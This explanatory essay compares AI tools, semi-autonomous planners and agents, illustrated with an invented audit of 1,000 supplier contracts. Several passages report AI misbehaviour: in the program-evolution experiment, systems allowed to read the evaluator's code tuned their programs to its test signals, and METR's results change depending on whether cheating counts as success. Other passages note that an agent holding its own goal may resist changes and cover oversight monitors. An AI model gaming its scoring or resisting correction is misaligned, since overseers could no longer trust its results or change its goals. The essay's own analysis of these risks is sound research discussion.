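# Dividing automated work between AI tools and planning agents

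## What tools, agents and planners are

Large language models are AI systems that take in and produce text. Firms use them to automate desk work such as reading documents, writing software and drafting reports. A small task needs one request and one answer, but a large job has to be divided. Its parts can go to AI systems that answer one bounded request at a time, to AI systems that plan and act over many steps, or to people. The division affects how many errors go uncaught, what the work costs, wages, and who is responsible for mistakes.

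A firm can decide how much a system may do without approval regardless of how capable the system is, though discussions of the subject often treat the two as one question.

### The systems and their roles

A tool-like AI, or tool for short, does one bounded task on request, returns the result and takes no further step by itself. Microsoft Copilot works this way when an office worker asks it to summarise a document: it writes the summary and stops. (Engineers also use "tool" for the software functions that an AI system calls, such as a calculator or a web search. That is a different sense of the word.)

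An agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses each action based on the result of the last one. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model on its own, which answers a query in a single pass, from an agent, which works in a loop of gathering what it needs, acting, reading the result and adjusting. To work this way, a model needs a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it memory, access to files or websites, and a rule for when to stop. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for example, reads a project's files, changes them, runs the tests and goes back to the code if the tests fail.

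A semi-autonomous system can plan and act over many steps but must return to a person at set points. Claude Code in its default setting is again an example, because it stops and asks before any action that its rules class as dangerous.

Planner and worker are roles within a job. The planner breaks the job into parts and assigns them, and a worker, which may be a tool or a small agent, carries out one part. Product documentation also calls the planner an orchestrator or lead agent, and the worker an executor or subagent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the planner draws up a graph of subtasks, showing which must finish before others can start, and hands each subtask to an executor. Many workers can run at once on subtasks that do not depend on one another, each given only its own part of the material.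 ARACNE, a research system that tests the security of computers over remote login, divides the work this way, with one part that sets the strategy and another that turns it into commands. Shahriar and colleagues found planner and executor to be the most common pattern among the multi-agent security systems they surveyed, although single agents that both plan and act still outnumber them.

Providers measure model use in tokens, units of text of roughly three quarters of an English word, and usually charge more per token for text the model writes than for text it reads. The price of a request therefore varies widely with the amount of text. Huang and Zhou compare a direct answer of about 500 tokens, which costs $0.0015, with a long deliberation of about 64,000 tokens, which costs $0.19.

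### An invented job: 1,000 supplier contracts

The following job is an invention, but an ordinary one. A firm must check 1,000 supplier contracts against the payments it has made. The work has four parts:

- Someone must decide what counts as a discrepancy. Does a price rise count if the supplier announced it by email and nobody amended the contract? A tool can draft a rule, and an agent can read a sample of contracts and list the cases the rule has to cover. A person has to choose, because the answer depends on what the firm wants to recover and from whom.
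- Each contract needs reading. This suits a tool: the same question 1,000 times, with the price, dates and discounts returned in a fixed form that ordinary software can compare with the payments. Where the terms lie scattered over several amendments, an agent can go and look for them.
- About 50 exceptions need judgement. An exception is a case that a worker cannot settle and passes up. An agent can collect the invoices and letters and set out the possible readings of a clause, and a person can then decide whether the firm overpaid.
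- Someone must write the report. A tool can draft it from the table of results, an agent can also trace each figure back to its contract, and a person signs it.

The parts also need coordinating. Suppose contract 400 contains a volume rebate that the rule does not mention. The rule changes, and the first 399 contracts need to be checked again. Either a person with a spreadsheet or a planner can manage this.

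Huang and Zhou describe a similar case, in which 500 contracts must be reviewed in eight hours before a company merger. Their design is modelled on a law firm. A "partner" system delegates to "associates", which delegate the reading of single clauses, and the system reviews many contracts in parallel. It may only make recommendations. The design is only a proposal, so it gives no evidence of how many errors such a system would make.

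### Capability and autonomy are separate

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes this separation most carefully. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has built an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The developer can choose that extent without changing the model or its surroundings.

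A firm can run a cheap model as an agent or a leading model as a tool. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, runs every model it measures in an agent's loop. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes gpt-oss-120b, an inexpensive OpenAI model that anyone can download, alongside much stronger models. Conversely, a leading model such as OpenAI's Astra 6.2, whose release Zvi noted in *AI #196* in November 2026, would be a tool if a firm put it behind a plain question box, however well it could plan. Claude Code offers a similar choice within a single product. According to Huang and Zhou, it has five permission tiers, from the default, which asks permission before doing anything dangerous, to one that never asks, and switching tiers doesn't change the model.

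*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes autonomy from agency, which is what a system is able to act upon. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and much autonomy. In the contract job, access to the bank account is a matter of agency, while whether the system needs permission to stop a payment is a matter of autonomy.

The essay then sets out five levels, each defined by the user's role. The last column applies them to the invented job.

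| Level | User's role | How the work divides | In the contract job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs. The system helps on request and carries out nothing without the user's approval. | A clerk opens each contract and asks for its payment terms. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both do parts of the work. The user can edit the plan and take over at any time. | The clerk takes the largest suppliers and the system takes the rest. |
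| 3 | Consultant | The system plans and works for long stretches, and asks for advice and preferences. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over. | The system proposes a rule for discrepancies, asks the finance manager about rebates and carries on. |
| 4 | Approver | The system asks only when it cannot get further, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent. | The system checks everything and asks before it writes to a supplier. |
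| 5 | Observer | The system runs to the end. The user can read its log and switch it off. | The finance manager receives a finished report. |

Tools belong at the less active end of level 1, since the essay's level-1 agent also watches what the user is doing and offers suggestions. A semi-autonomous planner belongs at level 3 if its set points are for advice, and at level 4 if they are only for permission. Level 5 has no set points.

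The user in this scheme may be another AI system. A planner is the user of its workers, so the contract readers can be at level 1 under a planner that is at level 3 under the finance manager. According to the essay, a team of only level-1 systems would stall because every member would be waiting for instructions. A team of only level-5 systems might exchange so few messages that people could hardly steer or audit it.

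The essay blurs its own distinction in one place. It proposes to find an agent's level by running the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adding a little more help from the user each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that passes without help counts as level 5. But this test measures capability, since it shows how little help the agent needs, and a developer may still have good reason to make the same agent consult the user.

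### How long a job one system can take on

METR measures the capability of AI models by their time horizon. It pays skilled people to carry out tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The figure describes how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it can run unattended, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

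Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the values in METR's data file as of October 6, 2026. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and release | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

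The best system in the file had a 50% chance of completing well-specified software work that would take a person about two working days, and an 80% chance of completing a morning's work. The two-day estimate is less reliable, because METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable and only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes what METR's David Rein wrote about the Opus 4.6 estimate: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The estimates can also depend heavily on how cheating is counted. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June, came out at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR endorsed neither figure.

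Why do the 50% and 80% figures lie so far apart? Both come from one curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, with task length on a logarithmic scale. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* is the steepness of the curve. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h / 4^(1/b). With *b* at 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. The Mythos figures imply a *b* of about 0.8 and a ratio of nearly six, and the Opus 4.6 figures imply about 0.6 and a ratio of ten.

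The curve is shallow because length is a poor guide to difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model reaches 80% success only at lengths so short that few tasks are impossible for it. Better models have not changed this much, since the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and climbs steadily after that. A single smooth curve is therefore least reliable for short tasks, such as reading a contract.

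Figures from work inside the AI companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 update, reports that its agents succeeded unaided on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. By these figures, agents succeed half the time on tasks of somewhere around two hours. Success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

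Naam's OpenAI figure is about a twelfth of METR's 3.1 hours for Mythos, and he concludes that METR's chart misleads. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, while by Naam's own account a specialist might need as little as a tenth of the time. OpenAI was using newer models than Mythos by October, so the like-for-like gap is probably wider. Messier tasks probably explain the rest.

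The contract job shows how much this matters. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because anyone could divide them up. By the same reasoning, reading the contracts is one short task done 1,000 times. If a clerk takes 20 minutes per contract, the Mythos curve gives a success rate of about 96%, or 40 wrong results. Naam's figures give a rate below 80%, or more than 200 wrong results. Both calculations rely on data from software work and can only illustrate the range. In either case, the errors would be unmarked among the correct results, unlike the 50 exceptions, which a worker detects and escalates.

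METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an evaluation published on November 20 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains on some capabilities and weaker results on work that requires judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what counts as a discrepancy and settling the 50 exceptions are closer to this kind of work than to a coding problem that can be checked automatically.

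## The view that tools should do the work and people choose the plans

Some researchers would leave people to decide what counts as a discrepancy, however capable AI becomes. In their view, AI systems should read, calculate, draft and propose plans, and people should choose among the plans. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) assumes that AI will in time automate every human task, often doing it better than any person could. He argues that even then nobody will need to give a single system a broad goal.

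### How bounded services could cover every task

Drexler describes AI in terms of services, each of which delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. His main example is a translation system, which takes in a text, returns it in another language and is then finished. More knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering would improve its translations, and Drexler sets no limit on how much knowledge could be useful. But if its developers train it for quality and efficiency, it remains a tool that applies all that knowledge to the translation, because plans about the future would only slow it down.

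A translator cannot audit a supplier, and any fixed collection of services would leave some tasks uncovered. Drexler therefore proposes adding a service that develops new services. It interprets a user's request, asks about anything unclear, suggests ways to meet the request, then builds and tests a system, monitors it in use and upgrades it. If some suppliers in the contract job sent handwritten rebate notes that the contract reader could not read, an agent in charge of the whole job would look for its own solution. Under Drexler's scheme, the firm would ask for a handwriting reader, the development service would build one, and the firm would test it on notes whose contents it already knew before adding it to the job.

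He calls the whole arrangement comprehensive AI services. It can come to cover any task, although no system inside it can do everything.

Drexler reasons that AI development itself could work this way, because AI will gradually automate human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. He points out that this research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and that none of them needs a system that is competent at everything. Stable systems can build other stable systems, so the field gets faster without any one machine rewriting itself. Much of the earlier writing had assumed that this acceleration would come from one agent improving itself.

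Drexler would let basic research run fast with little human guidance, because a better training algorithm has no effect on the world until somebody builds a product with it. He thinks product development needs close guidance, which he regards as part of making products useful rather than as slowing it down.

He expects developers to prefer services for ordinary engineering reasons. They can test a product thoroughly before release if it does not change itself in use, and they can pool experience from many copies, as makers of self-driving cars do. He sees little reason to build a self-transforming agent, because anyone able to build one could more easily build services that do the same work.

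Drexler expects people to want some agents, meaning systems that plan and act, and he treats them as one kind of product that the development service can supply for a set task. But he claims they are optional. The record since 2019 is mixed. AI systems now do part of AI research, as he expected, but at OpenAI they do it as agents that take on tasks of several hours. The writer Gwern has long objected that economic competition favours agents over tools.

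### The roles in an open agency

In a later essay, *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler applied the same thinking to large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, which need many skills over a long time. For narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving a car, he has no quarrel with a single agent. On a large project, a single agent would hold the goal, make the plan and carry it out in one opaque process. He proposes to split the work among separate roles, much as an organisation does. The contract job can illustrate each of them:

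- Proposing plans. Someone states the goal, with its budget and constraints, in a prompt, and several models each return plans. Most of the plans go in the bin. For the contracts, the models might return ten different rules for what counts as a discrepancy.
- Evaluating plans. Other models, independent of the proposers, compare and criticise the results. One critic might estimate how much money each rule would recover, and another how many suppliers would dispute it.
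- Choosing. The finance manager reads the leading rules with their criticisms and picks one.
- Carrying out. Separate systems take small steps, each with a schedule and a budget. Here they read the contracts and compare prices.
- Reporting. The readers return their results in a fixed form, with the clause that supports each one.
- Auditing. A system that took no part in the reading checks a sample of contracts again, and its findings can send the plan back for revision.

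Drexler lists reporting and auditing among the functions that should stay separate from the work itself, but he gives no procedure for either.

The split changes how people stay in control. An agent that holds its own goal may resist changes to it. In an open agency, the goal comes from a prompt, so people can change it by writing another. A plan must also be clear enough for other systems to carry out, so people can usually read it too. Drexler suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations.

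The essay says that critics "help select" the plans and that people direct the whole process, but it says little about why people should make the choice. The 2019 report gives the reasons. In trading or combat, a faster reaction can decide the outcome, which creates pressure to hand tactical control to AI. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, but speed matters less, and people can judge advice before they act on it. A system able to make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options, so leaving the choice to people need not lower its quality. Drexler adds that senior people will probably want to keep their authority.

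This reasoning fits the discrepancy rule well. The choice might take the finance manager an hour, and saving that hour would gain the job almost nothing. The reasoning fits less well when the plan keeps changing. If every tenth contract turns up a clause the rule does not cover, the readers will spend much of their time waiting, and confining AI to advice then reduces output. Drexler holds that human choice among strategies still allows a quick response to events. That seems right if the manager can decide in advance how the readers should handle surprises, but doubtful otherwise.

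An open agency can use highly capable components. As Drexler writes, "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The roles describe what a system is for, and a very capable model could fill any or all of them. The planner in the contract job could be the best model on the market and still have almost no autonomy, because it receives a goal with each request, returns a plan, and then has nothing further to pursue.

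Whether this works depends on how models behave when asked for plans. The essay treats language models as generators of varied text with no goals of their own, which fairly described models trained only to predict text. Even those models, Drexler notes, could simulate characters that acted as agents, and some of those characters had threatened people. Developers have since trained models heavily on multi-step tasks. A model trained this way might habitually pursue goals even when asked only for a plan, and the essay includes no test for this.

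### Scientist AI and the Cartesian cut

Drexler's open agency still uses agents to carry out plans. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors proposed building a system that does not act at all. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it. One part, a world model, generates theories that could account for the data, and another part uses those theories to answer questions. Both include explicit estimates of uncertainty, so each answer comes with a probability. If asked whether an emailed price rise binds the buyer, such a system might put the chance at 70% and give the competing readings of the contract, but it would not write to the supplier.

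Under the proposal, researchers could consult Scientist AI, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action before an agent takes it. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) still describes Scientist AI as a proposal and reports no measurements of its performance.

*The Cartesian Cut*, a theoretical paper, compares systems of this kind with agents. It describes today's agents as models that learned mostly from text, each placed inside a scaffold that enforces permissions and controls when to retry a failed step. The paper calls the boundary between model and scaffold the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division of mind from body. Information crosses this boundary only as text or other symbols, whereas in an animal's brain, prediction and control of the body are tightly connected.

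Designers can put control on either side of the boundary, and the paper distinguishes three designs by where they put it.

| Design | Where control lies | Main strength | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | With people and institutions, backed by tight limits in software | Planning, checking and monitoring by systems that do not act on their own | Persuasion, badly calibrated advice, people relying on it too much |
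| Cartesian agents, the usual design today | Shared between the model and the scaffold | Quick gains from adding software functions, with steps that developers can log and limit | Sensitivity to small changes in the scaffold, and errors that compound over long jobs |
| Integrated agents | Mostly inside the model | Adapting to disturbances where feedback is plentiful | Hard to constrain or audit |

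Drexler's side emphasises that people can read and change a rule that sits outside the model. A firm can check a payment limit written into the scaffold, but if the model has only learned to be careful with payments, the firm has to infer the limit from its behaviour. A drawback of this separation is that small changes in how the scaffold presents information can alter what the system does. They can also hide abilities that a later fix suddenly releases, which makes tests less informative.

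Bounded services can also fail. A system that cannot act can still steer people by choosing which options to show them and in what order. If the finance manager always takes the rule at the top of the list, the system has in effect made the choice. Poor advice can also do widespread damage if many firms receive it. Readable reasoning gives only partial protection, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones behind its answer. Drexler's argument about readable plans still partly holds, since the manager can see what a plan will do even if she cannot trust the stated reasons for it.

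The paper predicts that control will move into the model unless someone works to prevent it. When developers train models on the results of long tasks, the models learn for themselves when to stop, which function to use and how to recover from an error. The scaffold's rules then matter less, even where they remain. Companies may also sell the model and scaffold as one product, so that customers no longer see the boundary between them. The paper reports no experiments and leaves open which design will be more robust.

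### A test of separated roles

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this view with an experiment on program evolution, a method in which AI writes a program, an evaluator scores it, and later attempts build on the better ones. The experiment separates the roles of steering the search, writing each program and judging the result. In older systems, a fixed program steers the search and a single call to a model writes each program. In newer ones, a coding agent does both.

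EvoTrias divides the work among three components. A search program picks the earlier attempts that the next one should build on and the lessons to pass along. A coding agent writes the new program however it chooses, and a private evaluator scores it. Software outside the agent enforces this division by checking each action before it runs. In one case it stopped an agent from opening the evaluator's code, and in another from reading results that the search program had not assigned to it. It also tracks which tasks have finished by using events in the host software rather than the agents' reports.

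The most useful comparison changed only who directed the work. Both versions used the same model, instructions for writing, evaluator and budget of 50 tasks, with three runs on each of two problems. One problem was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The other was to write a filter that removes noise from signals.

| | Search program steers | Coding agent steers |
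|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, average score | 2.634 | 2.625 |
| Signal filtering, average score | 0.760 | 0.639 |
| Circle packing, tokens per run | 25.9 million | 33.2 million |
| Signal filtering, tokens per run | 27.6 million | 32.8 million |

Separation gave higher scores on both problems, and the agent that directed its own search used 19% to 28% more tokens. It had to reread a history that grew with every round, so each task near the end of a run used 1.7 to 1.9 times as many tokens as one near the start. When the search program was in charge, the ratio was 1.1 to 1.2. The circle scores are so close to the best known result that they are weak evidence. The gap in signal filtering is large, but it comes from six runs whose scores varied a lot.

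The search program contains rules that Ai and colleagues designed for this purpose, while the agent got an explanation of its functions and had to find its own strategy. The result may therefore partly reflect good search rules rather than the separation itself.

They also tested the effect of keeping the evaluator private by letting three systems read the code that scored the signal filters. Scores rose by 0.093 on average, but on new kinds of signal and noise the gain was only 0.009, and two of the three systems did worse than without access. One program written with access to the code recognised the five kinds of test signal and applied a separately tuned method to each. This is good evidence for keeping the evaluator private, at least where a system could fit its answer to a fixed set of test cases.

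The paper's headline saving of 64% comes from a looser comparison, with four agents running a rival system called CORAL. Over seven mathematics problems, a full EvoTrias run cost $41 on average and the four CORAL agents cost $115. The 64% figure overstates what separation alone saves, because CORAL ran four complete agents and kept the best result. The older systems, which write each program with a single model call, cost less than either.

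CORAL's less restricted agents led on three of 12 mathematics and systems problems (autocorrelation, load balancing and scheduling). On 30 harder programming problems, EvoTrias had the higher average, 65.4 against 61.9, but it scored zero on four problems, compared with two for CORAL. Ai and colleagues think access to the full history may have helped CORAL's agents repair failed attempts. EvoTrias's overall lead over the four agents was not statistically significant on either set of problems.

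This only partly supports the view that tools should do the work. It supports taking the steering and judging away from the worker, but the worker in EvoTrias is an agent, and on one task it had to be. Ai and colleagues asked the system to improve OR-Tools, Google's optimisation software, whose 680,000 lines of code are far too many for a model to read in one request. The agent found the relevant functions itself and improved the solver's score by 13.2% on 300 test problems. Without the search program, the same agent improved it by 4.6% in 50 rounds. No person chose the plans in any of these experiments, so they don't test how well people would do it.

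### Whether harmless parts can drift

A system may move towards an outcome that nobody chose even when each part does its bounded task properly. Suppose the firm repeats the contract check every quarter. The proposers suggest new discrepancy rules, the critics rank them by how much money they would recover, and the finance manager approves the top-ranked one. The rules grow harsher each time, and after two years the best suppliers have left. No component had the goal of squeezing suppliers, and inspecting any one of them would reveal nothing wrong.

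Drexler accepts that something like this could happen. In his 2019 report, he calls for more study of how to avoid agent-like behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole, and of how evolutionary pressure might produce strategic behaviour in systems that are nominally not agents. He also warns that competition may favour systems that give appealing advice over those that give good advice.

In the steering experiment, when the coding agents steered, each could write lessons for later agents. They wrote 35 to 45 per run, and about 90% came from attempts that had changed the score by less than 2%. Each run began with four approaches, but after the opening round the agents followed only one or two, although nobody had told them to narrow the search. In all six runs, the best final program descended from the approach that had scored highest at the start. When the search program decided which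 lessons to keep, nearly all the approaches stayed in use, and the early leader did not produce the best final program in any of the six runs.

Drexler replies that a collection of agents does not automatically behave like one large agent, even if each member is rational. Designers decide which parts can communicate, what resources each one has and whether it can change. He considers collusion between parts fragile and easy to disrupt. The open agency also adds critics that are independent of one another and of the proposers. In the contract job, the firm could add a critic that counts complaints from suppliers and have an auditor compare each new rule with the one from two years earlier.

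The steering experiment gives this reply some support, since a check outside the agents kept the search broad. However, the designers of that experiment had a score that captured what they wanted. Supplier goodwill has no such score, and the firm will add a critic for it only if somebody notices that it matters. The finance manager is the most likely person to notice, because she sees the whole plan when she chooses it. But *The Cartesian Cut* warns that people in her position can stop exercising real control and come to accept whatever the system recommends.

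## The view that autonomous agents will do most of the work

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will displace tools for two reasons. First, an agent acts without waiting for a person, so it gets results sooner and, in some fields, with fewer mistakes. If a finance manager approves whatever the system recommends, her approval mostly adds delay, and Gwern expects much human approval to end up this way. Second, a system that can choose its own data, computation and experiments becomes better at thinking, so he expects agents to give better answers even to plain questions.

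Gwern was replying to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Karnofsky described such software as first calculating which action scores best, then either displaying the result for a person to use or carrying out the action. Programmers can separate these two steps, so he thought they could keep the powerful calculation and leave the action to people.

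### Where people slow the work down

Gwern's argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much a faster part speeds up the whole. If people account for a share *s* of the total time, and AI does everything else *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

The factor never exceeds 1/*s*, however large *k* becomes. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can never make the firm more than twice as fast, and competitors without an overseer will beat it.

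In the contract job, suppose a clerk takes 20 minutes to read each of the thousand contracts, or 333 hours in all, and people spend another 30 hours on the rule, the exceptions and the report. If AI does the reading in one hour, the job shrinks from 363 hours to 31 and runs nearly 12 times faster. If a clerk must also spend two minutes approving each reading, that adds 33 hours, more than all the real decisions take, and the job runs less than six times faster. Taking people out of those decisions as well would save 30 hours, but the firm, unlike a trader, probably loses nothing by waiting a few days.

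Anthropic has run into this limit as its model Claude writes more of the company's code. Human code review has become the constraint, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* show that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August 2026, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. People could not approve every action at that volume. A monitoring program checks each action before it runs, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Gwern's prediction has largely come true at Anthropic for small approvals.

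Some of his cases concern errors or a shortage of people. The US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the workload was leading them to approve decisions without scrutiny. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing and the person picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Human players now mostly prepare openings.

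Chess has a fixed definition of winning, so once programs were better at winning, people could contribute little during play. But in the contract job, someone still has to decide what the firm wants. Gwern would answer that people want results more than advice, just as a driver wants to arrive and doesn't care about the route for its own sake. He accepts that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

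### Whether freedom to act improves thinking

Gwern's second argument is that an agent can do anything a tool can do, because it can always choose not to act, and it can do better where acting helps. He adds that the agent must have enough experience to learn when acting is useless. This condition matters in practice, since the coding agent in the steering experiment did worse when it controlled its own search.

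His stronger reason is that some information is much more useful than the rest. Suppose a supplier dropped a discount from its standard contract at some unknown date, and the firm has 1,000 of that supplier's contracts in date order. A system that can choose what to read opens the middle one, checks which half contains the change, and repeats this on that half, finding the exact place in about ten readings. A system that gets contracts at random needs hundreds to come within a few places of it. On simple problems of this kind, choosing examples generally reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). The gap can be wider in physical tasks. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from.

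Gwern finds such choices at every stage of building and running a neural network, but most don't require the finished product to be an agent.

| What the system chooses | Gwern's example | When | Must the product be an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of a request to work on, and for how long | Attention, which concentrates computation on the relevant parts of a text or image | During use | No |
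| Which examples to learn from | Active learning, in which the system asks for the data it is least sure about | During training | No |
| Its own design | Programs that search for better network structures | Before training | No |
| What to try in its surroundings | A robot arm learning to grip | During training or use | Only if it must experiment during the job |

Nearly all current language models use attention, even when they only summarise one document. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which made it as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. A version that only named the best next move would be a tool, and it would keep all the strength it gained from self-play.

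Most of the argument therefore concerns how developers build AI. It gives them a strong reason to use agents in the laboratory, but they could still give their customers tools, as in Drexler's plan for a service that develops other services. The argument also applies to how customers use AI when the job itself involves finding things out, such as searching for a missing amendment or running code to see whether it works.

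Training and use are harder to separate when a product keeps learning from its customers. Gwern calls Google Maps a possible "secret agent". Each driver only gets a route, but Google constantly tests variations on its users, who change the traffic by following the routes. YouTube deliberately made a similar change when it stopped simply predicting the next video a viewer would watch and began using reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the consequences of its choices. In a 2019 talk, the work's lead author called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that it could lead users "toward a different state".

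### Firms made of copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extends the case for agents from single tasks to whole companies. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he assumes AI will be able to do basically anything a person can. He is only "25% sure" that his picture of these firms is roughly right. He thinks people focus too much on how smart each system will be and too little on what follows from its being digital.

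Hiring and training good people is slow and expensive, but firms could copy a good AI worker, or a whole team that works well together, for the price of the computing. Patel imagines copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers, reviewing every code change and answering every customer. A central AI could also absorb everything its copies had seen, through summaries or direct changes to its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), whereas a human chief executive sees filtered reports. Gwern had noted that companies cannot reproduce themselves because they consist of people, but a successful automated firm could copy its entire organisation into a new industry.

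Patel therefore expects much larger firms. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who held that companies exist because dealing with outsiders is costly, and that they grow as their internal costs fall. He doubts that one firm would take over everything, because a firm's internal plans can drift from reality, and profits and losses provide an outside check.

Copying agents is already common. Any firm can run 1,000 copies of one contract reader, but if the reader misunderstands volume rebates, every copy will make the same mistake, and comparing their answers will not reveal it. Merging is much more speculative. Agents today mostly exchange text, and Patel concedes in a footnote that expressing ideas in a limited number of tokens may be useful because it forces the sender to work out what matters.

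He also claims that copies would have no aims of their own to pursue at the firm's expense, but that is true only if the original had none. By his own account, this problem would get worse at the top, because the AI running the firm would know everything about it while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. The firm he describes would escape the limits on hiring and on managers' attention, but it would be harder for its owners to check.

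### Agents with bounded goals

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor accepts many of Gwern's examples but doubts that they lead to AI with broad, lasting goals. Following Drexler, the blogger calls software more agent-like when its goals cover many areas and long periods. By that standard, a system that takes a hundred steps to check one supplier and then stops is barely an agent. Gwern's argument about speed gives a company good reason to let the system take those steps alone, but no obvious reason to give it a goal that outlasts the job.

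In trading, for example, a firm could do all the learning and make all the strategic decisions before trading starts, when people have time to take part. During trading, the program would only react to patterns in numbers, and a separate process would improve it afterwards. The blogger expects this to earn about as much as a program told to maximise returns over many years. Gwern had written that traders want "a money pump spitting cash at us". The blogger would not trust a human-level AI to choose one, because it might not distinguish a pump that breaks down gracefully from one that collapses like Bernie Madoff's fraud.

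This reply is weaker on whether goals will stay bounded. The blogger imagines running a pizza company. The owner can direct a few hundred employees in detail. With thousands, he has to let them decide how to balance taste against health, and if he invests in many companies, he rewards profit and leaves long-term plans to the companies. Each step towards broader goals saves him time on supervision. After the third quarterly check of the contracts, the finance manager might likewise replace the detailed task with a standing instruction to keep supplier costs down. The blogger concedes that such pressures exist, and predicts that bounded services will reach human level between months and a decade before AI systems with broad goals do.

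### How much research two laboratories delegate

AI companies have gone furthest in handing work to agents, and two of them publish figures about it. Anthropic rates its own AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None had reached AL5, where a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

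By these figures, people still closely directed more than 60% of the work, but the share that Claude leads had grown very fast. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting share as 1% in March, which makes the rise even steeper.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. As recently as May, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. But over the previous six months, people had needed to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities.

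Whether agents already do most of the work at OpenAI depends on how one measures work. Agents run for more hours than people work, but people make most of the large decisions and rescue many of the long tasks. Running time is also a poor measure of output, since an agent can spend an afternoon on a dead end. A rescue may take only a single correction, in which case the agent still did nearly all of the task.

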